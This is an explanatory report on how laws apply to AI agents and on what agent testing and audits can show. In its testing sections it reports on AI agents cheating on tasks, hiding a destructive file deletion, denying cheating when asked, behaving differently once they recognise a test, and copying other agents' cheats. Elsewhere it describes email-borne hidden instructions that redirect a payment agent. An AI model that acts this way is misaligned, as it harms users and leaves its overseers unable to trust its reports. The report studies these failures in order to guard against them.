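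The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank if its weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The agencies have promised to ask the industry about generative and agentic AI.

The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. Examiners are to judge a system by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach classifies agents better than the computing thresholds in the frontier laws do.

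An examiner could ask a bank for its agent's test results and a record of the agent's purpose, the systems it can access and the actions it can take. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards. A bank with none of these records would not breach the framework.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to go further (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Recent federal policies, by contrast, make it harder to criticise a bank formally. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap them,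 warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

Ordinary lending law still applies even where the guidance is silent. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its AI lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants.

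### Medical devices that change after approval

In the United States, an agent that diagnoses patients is probably a medical device, while one that only books appointments is not. The maker of a diagnostic agent normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. For most devices that need review, the maker must show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. For diagnostic software, this often means comparing its results with specialists' findings on patient data that the developers did not use for training.

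An approved product that later changes may need a new application. To avoid repeated applications, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA in 2022 to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks.

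Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs and wants to retrain it later with pictures from new cameras. The company could submit a plan that requires the new version to find at least 92% of the cancers in a test set that the developers never use for training, without raising more false alarms than the old version. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the company has to keep the old version or apply to the FDA again.

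The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider assessed in advance, but most providers of high-risk systems under Annex III do their own assessments. Under the American plan, an official agrees to the test and the pass mark before the company knows the result, so the company cannot quietly switch to an easier test afterwards.

This method would suit some changes to agents. The recruitment agent's provider could agree in advance that a new model version must rank a fixed set of applications without widening the gap between men and women. The provider would need its model supplier to keep the old version available during the test. The method is much weaker for an agent with an open-ended job, because nobody can list all the ways its behaviour might change. It also doesn't cover behavioural drift, because drift is unplanned.

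### Product liability and a harmful payment

The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. For an agent, the manufacturer is normally the software firm, and the AI developer may also be liable for a defective component. A deployer is usually outside the directive, but it can be liable as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own brand or substantially modifies it.

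Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The shop therefore has no claim if the refund agent pays a fraudster.

A harmful payment could still lead to damage that the directive covers. Suppose a woman buys an agent to pay her household bills, and instructions hidden in an email make it send her €900 heating payment to a criminal. The supplier cuts off her heating, the pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins her furniture. She cannot recover the €900 under the directive, but she could try to claim for the furniture:

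1. *She makes a plausible case.* She gives the court the email, her bank statement and the supplier's notice. At this stage she doesn't have to explain how the agent failed.
2. *The court orders disclosure.* The manufacturer must hand over relevant evidence that it holds, such as logs of the payment, results of hijacking tests and records of updates. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
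3. *The court considers whether to presume a defect.* It must do so if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. It must also do so if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. *The court considers the cause.* It presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the cause or both, but she must still show that what it presumes is likely.
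5. *The manufacturer can rebut the presumptions.* Its logs might show, for example, that the agent warned her about the payment and she approved it anyway.

Causation is the weakest part of her claim, because burst pipes are not a typical result of a misdirected payment. The manufacturer could also argue that a defect must concern safety, and that people do not expect a payment agent to protect their plumbing. The claim would be much easier to make if an agent had given someone the wrong dose of medicine.

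According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a company may have to present its evidence in a form people can understand, instead of just handing over its files. This matters for agents because a raw log can contain thousands of tool calls. But a company can disclose only what it has, so one that never kept logs may avoid the presumption that applies when evidence is withheld. It would then struggle to rebut the other presumptions. The directive's recitals also suggest that a court can presume a defect if the product could not keep logs that the law required. That will help people harmed by high-risk systems once the AI Act's logging duty begins in December 2027, but the duty does not cover the household agent.

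The directive partly accounts for products that change. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by missing safety updates, for as long as it controls the software.

#### Which countries are ready

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

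These delays matter because an individual generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive. In a country that misses the deadline, the claimant must rely on the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The national versions may also differ. For example, the Finnish and Swedish drafts appear to make the presumption for technically complex cases easier to obtain.

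The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Incidents with agents have revived debate about liability, including liability for harm during tests before release (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In October, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

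### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, including decisions about hiring and access to education (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It would therefore cover the recruitment agent if the agent's rankings affected who got an interview, even if a recruiter made the final choice. It probably would not cover the refund agent.

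Colorado's legislature removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law instead requires notice before use, records kept for three years, plain-language explanations, a right to correct data and meaningful human review (Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, 2026). It also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of AI tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

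These duties produce evidence about individual cases. A rejected applicant may learn why the agent ranked her low, but the employer no longer has to check in advance whether the agent ranks women lower in general. An official would have to compare many applicants' records to find that pattern.

Existing discrimination laws still apply when a firm uses an agent. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. An employer whose agent did the same could face a similar claim, even without a statute specific to AI.

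### Claims about what an AI product can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims, and it expects companies to have evidence for performance claims before advertising them. DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. Workado advertised a tool as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text, but the FTC said the tool scored 53% on general content in independent tests. The resulting 2025 order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

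States can bring similar cases. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company settled in 2024, paying no fine but agreeing to explain how it calculated such figures.

If the software firm advertised that its agent handles 95% of refund requests correctly, it would need tests on realistic requests that cover the whole task, including the payment. But a company that publishes no figures has no such claim to defend, so this law can discourage firms from publishing them, just as SB 53 can encourage vague safety commitments. Federal enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration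 told it to review earlier AI cases.

### What can be enforced now

| Rule | Enforceable against an agent's deployment or sale on 5 December 2026? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Data protection authorities and affected people |
| DORA | Yes, against financial companies | Financial supervisors |
| US model-risk guidance and OCC framework | No | Bank supervisors can act only under other rules |
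| US medical device law | Yes, if the agent is a device | FDA |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | No, it applies only to later products | Injured people, under national law |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
| Consumer protection law | Yes | FTC and state attorneys general |

For most deployments in the EU, the GDPR is the strongest of these rules, because an authority can demand a firm's records before anyone proves harm. In the United States, a firm that deploys an agent faces more legal risk from discrimination, lending and consumer laws than from guidance about AI. The penalties so far are weaker evidence of how authorities will treat agents, because they concern scoring systems, chatbots and advertising claims. None of these cases tested how a court would assign responsibility for a wrong payment among a shop, a software firm and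 an AI developer.

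## What tests of agents can and cannot establish

A shop sued by a customer over a broken promise, a developer filing a Model Report and a firm selling a recruitment agent would all rely on test results. Each result comes from a limited number of runs, on one version of the agent, under conditions the tester chose. Courts and regulators must decide broader questions, such as whether the firm took enough care or whether the agent will perform consistently for years. How far a test supports such conclusions depends partly on statistics and partly on how closely the test resembles the agent's real work.

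### What 300 clean runs support

Suppose the software firm runs its refund agent on 300 invented complaints and finds no wrong payments. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives roughly the same limit.

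A limit of 1% still allows many failures if the agent is busy:

| Test runs, all without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Daily failures at that rate, with 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The test does not establish whether the true rate is much lower than the limit. One wrong payment in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

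The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the complaints are a random sample of those the agent will receive, that the testers notice every failure, and that the agent stays the same. The runs are not independent if the firm writes only ten complaints and runs each one 30 times. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given complaint, the 300 runs provide no more information than ten would, and the agent could still fail on up to 26% of complaints.

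When criminals choose the messages an agent receives, those messages are not a random sample. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched on 1 December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes results from a November contest in which people tried to break models' safeguards. Against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts. The attacker could then reuse the message that worked, and the failure rate from the test would no longer describe how often the agent fails.

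### Errors over a long task

Failure rates for single steps can also mislead. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get about 99.98% of steps right. At 90% per step, the pass rate China sets for a chatbot's answers, it would complete about one task in 200 without an error.

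The 61% figure is calculated as if errors were independent. The agent could complete up to 99% of tasks without error if the errors were all concentrated in a few tasks, but only 50% if no task had more than one. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, so a wrong step does not always ruin the task. The firm can avoid these uncertainties by counting how many whole tasks the agent completes correctly, from the customer's message to the payment, but each test then takes longer and costs more.

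### How the prompt and the scaffold change the result

A firm tests a model together with instructions and software, and changing the instructions or software can matter as much as changing the model. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that this scaffolding is still a key factor in what the most advanced systems can do, so a test with a poor scaffold can understate a model's ability.

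Test scores can also overstate ability. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated, for example, by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

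Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately. The strictest prompt included a list of forbidden methods and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when told not to. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, but readers could not interpret them without knowing the prompt.

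It can also be unclear what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that tested OpenAI's Astra model on its "ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and the model did not use the engine in any of five further games. Five games can only show that the rate of engine use is likely below about 45%, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is unlikely to be chance. Part of the apparent misconduct probably came from a vague instruction. A shop that tells its agent to "resolve complaints quickly" may also get behavior it did not intend.

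### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so even a large number of clean test runs can be weak evidence about real use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of a firm's 300 test runs and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 60 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use. If those are also clean, they support a failure rate below about 5%, instead of the 1% that 300 unrecognised runs would support. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect one.

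The firm rarely knows what share of tests its model recognises. A model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The firm can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic names, old customer messages and working copies of its tools. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to reduce the risk that models recognise tests.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. Hoang's prompt told Astra that it was being evaluated, and Astra still used the chess engine. A model might also take more liberties in a test because no real person can be harmed. Testers therefore cannot correct the result by simply assuming that the model behaves worse in real use.

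Asking the model what it did is also a poor check, so testers need the record of the agent's actions. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### From the test environment to real customers

Anthropic's vending-machine agent improved greatly in the company's own offices but then lost more than $1,000 in a newspaper's offices. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why this kind of gap is difficult to close by testing before release. An agent can take a different sequence of steps each time it does the same task, and the number of possible sequences may be unlimited. Some violations also arise only from the sequence as a whole. Reading a customer database and sending an email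 are each harmless, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking the database.

Legal compliance is hard to test for the same reason. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) criticises tests that reward an agent for completing a task even if it broke the rules. It introduces a benchmark, MAC-Bench, that examines the agent's whole record when obeying the rules conflicts with completing the task.

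Aithos, a Dutch non-profit, tested compliance with EU law more directly. It put 12 models in simulated jobs in which they could reach their goal only by breaking the law. Each of the ten scenarios covered one provision, six from the AI Act and four from the GDPR. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes one in which a user asks an assistant to pretend to be human to book a dentist's appointment. Three AI models and human judges decided whether each response was lawful.

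*AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in 54% of cases. The worst, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, complied in 7%, and the French developer Mistral's model complied in less than 12%.

These results are a serious warning to a firm that assumes a model will refuse unlawful requests by itself. But every scenario made lawbreaking necessary for success, so the results do not show that Claude breaks the law in 46% of its ordinary work. Aithos also did not tell the models to follow EU law, because it wanted to measure their default behaviour. A recruitment agent with clear instructions might do much better, but the firm would have to test that itself.

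The tests also cover only ten situations, one for each provision. Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act* reports more than 3,000 tests, or roughly 25 for each model in each situation if Aithos spread them evenly. That is enough to measure behaviour in those situations fairly well, but it provides little evidence about the rest of what each provision covers. Some of the legal judgements are also open to dispute. In one case, Claude used employees' performance and leave records to rank them by how likely they were to resign. The study treated this as inferring emotions, although an intention to leave a job is not obviously an emotion.

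*EU-Agent-Bench*, a benchmark from 2025, is closer to a shop's situation because its users make innocent requests that an agent could handle unlawfully. A firm would want both kinds of test, since an agent might refuse an openly unlawful goal but mishandle personal data during a routine task.

Reports from users can reveal problems that testers did not look for. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 unverified complaints about agents, sorted into categories by a language model. Only 6% concern reward hacking (cheating to get a good score), while 43% concern agents that did more than the user wanted and 17% concern destructive actions such as deleting files. Nobody knows how many runs succeeded, so the complaints cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They do suggest that a firm that tests only for cheating would miss much of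 what its customers complain about.

### How quickly results go out of date

Gray Swan's test of 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks gives a good idea of how much depends on the model inside an agent. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

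| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its advantage over Gemini 4 Neon could be much smaller than the difference between their averages.

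An average can also hide a problem in one kind of work. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%, but a buyer whose work resembled that scenario would face the 20% rate. Models also rank differently depending on the risk being tested. For example, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material they read.

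Test results can become inaccurate when the model changes. If a firm replaced Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, its file would overstate how often its agent cheats. If it then moved to Gemini 4 Hydrogen to save money, the rate could rise more than fourfold while the file still described Opus 5.5. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay relatively stable after release. Old results may stop being accurate long before the law requires a new assessment.

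### Agents that see one another's work

Most of these tests examine agents one at a time, but firms increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent had a programming problem, and one of the tests used to check its code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

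When agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Reporting the 7% figure in a safety file would accurately describe single agents but be almost useless for predicting what a team would do.

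Agents copied the cheat partly because the record marked it as accepted. Adding one line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Catching a violation is therefore not enough if other agents can still see it in the record. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the record may have given agents both a way to pass and apparent permission to use it.

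Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This violates the failure-rate calculation's assumption that failures are independent. If one agent's failure makes others more likely, failures cluster. A firm with thousands of agents could see no failures for weeks and then hundreds in a day, and the weeks without failures would have made it too confident.

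Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from the OpenAI models. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, which suggests its cheating rate in that setting is below about 3.5%. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a buyer cannot assume that one developer's models are always safer in groups.

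Every task in the experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It is therefore unclear whether refund agents that share a memory would copy one another's wrong payments. A firm could test this by planting a wrongly approved refund in the memory and counting how many agents imitate it.

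### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom apply these calculations to a real product, because the developers of 25 of the 30 agents in the latest AI Agent Index disclosed no internal safety results. If a firm does not publish its tests, a buyer who finds a capability score for the agent's underlying model still does not know how often the agent makes a wrong payment, or whether a claim that it rarely does is based on 30 error-free runs or 300,000.

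### What would make the evidence stronger

*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Some improvements require only changes in how agents are released and reported on, not new science.

#### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a firm gives the agent a small share of the real work before expanding its use. If the refund agent will eventually handle 100,000 complaints a day, the firm could start with 1,000 a day. Three days without a wrong payment would be evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a limit ten times lower than the original test could support. The complaints would also be real, so the firm would have less reason to worry about artificial conditions or about the model recognising a test.

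The drawback is that some customers bear the risk. Fraud may also come to light weeks later, so three days with no detected fraud may not have been free of it. Criminals may ignore the agent until it handles more money, and some interactions between agents may appear only when many are running. At 1,000 runs a day, it would take 300 days to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, and the firm would probably have replaced the model before then.

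#### Monitoring in use

*Monitoring in use* lets a firm catch failures that tests missed. Kaptein and colleagues propose software outside the agent that checks each step before it happens, in light of everything the agent has done so far. The software could let a refund agent read customer records and send emails, but block an email to an outside address once the agent has read those records. An instruction in the prompt would only make a leak of customer data less likely, and removing the agent's access to email would also prevent useful work. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments testing it.

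Monitoring for rare failures also takes a lot of staff time. Suppose 100 of 100,000 daily runs go wrong, and a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the good runs. Staff would receive about 1,090 alerts a day, and only about one in 12 would be a real failure. They might soon start dismissing alerts without reading them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

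#### Safety cases

A *safety case* connects evidence to a specific claim and states the assumptions that link them. The software firm might claim that its agent will not lose more than £5,000 a day in wrong refunds. Tests alone would be weak support for this claim, because 1,000 wrong refunds of £40 would cost £40,000. But if the payment service blocks all refunds above a daily total of £5,000, the claim holds even if the model fails constantly. The safety case then depends on the payment service enforcing the limit, which engineers can check much more easily than a language model's behaviour.

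The firm would need a separate argument about customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses, and a tight daily limit would make that problem worse. The party making a safety case also wants to sell something, so the case is most useful when a sceptical reader can challenge it. The Model Report under the EU's Code comes close to a safety case, because the developer must justify its conclusion about risk and state what would undermine it.

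#### Reporting standards

*Reporting standards* would let readers judge the other evidence. A usable report on an agent would state:

- the exact model version, prompt, tools and scaffold
- the number of different scenarios and the number of runs of each
- what counted as a failure, and who or what checked the records
- the result for each scenario, with its margin of error
- whether the testers looked for cheating and for signs that the model recognised the test
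- whether the agent worked alone or could see other agents' work
- which later changes would require a new test.

A firm that has run a proper evaluation already has most of this information, so publishing it would take little extra work. Publication would have revealed the gap between the 41.5% and 26.1% scores in the hacking study. Regulators could require this information without choosing the tests or the pass marks, and New York's new office may consider further reporting rules. The EU's Code already requires signatories to send the AI Office samples of what the model did in each relevant evaluation, but five samples will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100 runs.

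## Independent evaluators and the access they need

A firm that reports its tests in detail still decides which tests to report. Suppose the software firm runs its refund agent on 400 complaints, excludes 100 as unrealistic, and reports that the agent handled the other 300 without failures. Only someone who can see the original records could tell whether the agent failed on the excluded 100. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information about leading models rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. They do not expect publishing more to solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

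An outside check can be useful even if the firm is honest. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on its models' risks, including the risks of automating AI research. METR read a private version and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

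### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

Among the EU's rules for general-purpose models, only the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) quote in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These tests come on top of the developer's own. A developer can go without them in two situations:

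- for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process
- the developer started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified.

A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The developer chooses the evaluator and doesn't need a public body's approval. Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. If several candidates qualify, the developer can pick the most lenient one.

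Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute. Evaluators under the Code instead test what a model does, so a company could do well on one check and badly on the other. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers nationally.

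### What each level of access allows

An assessor's conclusions depend on what the developer lets the assessor see:

| Access | What the assessor can check | What the assessor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the model fails the assessor's own tests | That customers get the same version, and that the model did not recognise the test |
| Model internals | Whether activity inside the network suggests lying or recognition of a test | That the developer would notice and respond |
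| Staff and records | Whether the developer ran the tests it reports and acted on warnings | That the records are complete |
| Training runs | Whether training rewarded cheating, and when a behaviour first appeared | That later changes did not alter the behaviour |

Most outside testing has consisted of querying a nearly finished model. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it has an interest in wider access, but its reasoning is sound, because no test of a finished model can show whether the developer's monitors cover every agent its staff use.

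Brundage and colleagues use differences in access to define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

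They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally impossible for now, so no current audit can rule out determined deception. Their proposal draws on existing practice in AI and other industries. Several of them work for organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo.

One of their recommendations, which suits agents particularly well, is that an audit report state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor had assessed the refund agent with a £40 payment limit, the findings would lapse when the shop raised the limit to £400.

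#### Trading access for data

An auditor needs data and computing power as well as access to the model, though developers and auditors argue mainly about access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far these three can substitute for one another. They set up artificial audits in which they already knew the right answers. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's work. They varied how much of the target model the probe had access to, how many queries it received, and its size.

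| Audit task | Target models | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether a developer has swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals, especially the layers nearest the input |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one hidden layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger probe |

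Deeper access did not always help the probe detect kinds of lies that were not in its training data, but using a larger probe did.

Testing for discrimination can require many queries. Suppose the recruitment agent shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. With 100 test applications from each group, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 12 points, so the auditor cannot rule out chance. With 1,000 from each group, the margin falls to about four points, which is enough to establish the gap. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the model's design to do this, so an authority could investigate discrimination without asking for trade secrets.

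An auditor probably needs to examine a model's internals to find deception. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the organisers hid an objective in a model. One team had the model's weights and training data, and another could only send queries. Only the team with fuller access discovered the objective.

The exact trade-offs may not carry over to real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny models, and a real auditor does not have known answers to train a probe on. A better method might also extract more information from the same access.

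### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, developers kept tight control over outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts requiring assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. The contract terms were also confidential.

In 2026, developers began to let assessors work inside their companies. METR carried out the first such assessment in March, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the employee found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about.

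An investigation at OpenAI that summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, was more constrained. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

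In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication.

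Six METR employees now work at Anthropic on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

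| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Company's power over publication | Can require some redactions, but cannot veto the conclusions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |

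All three assessors may tell readers if redactions affect their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which can delay publication. The Code's limit of 30 business days covers evaluators who test models already on the market, so it may not apply to work on unreleased models.

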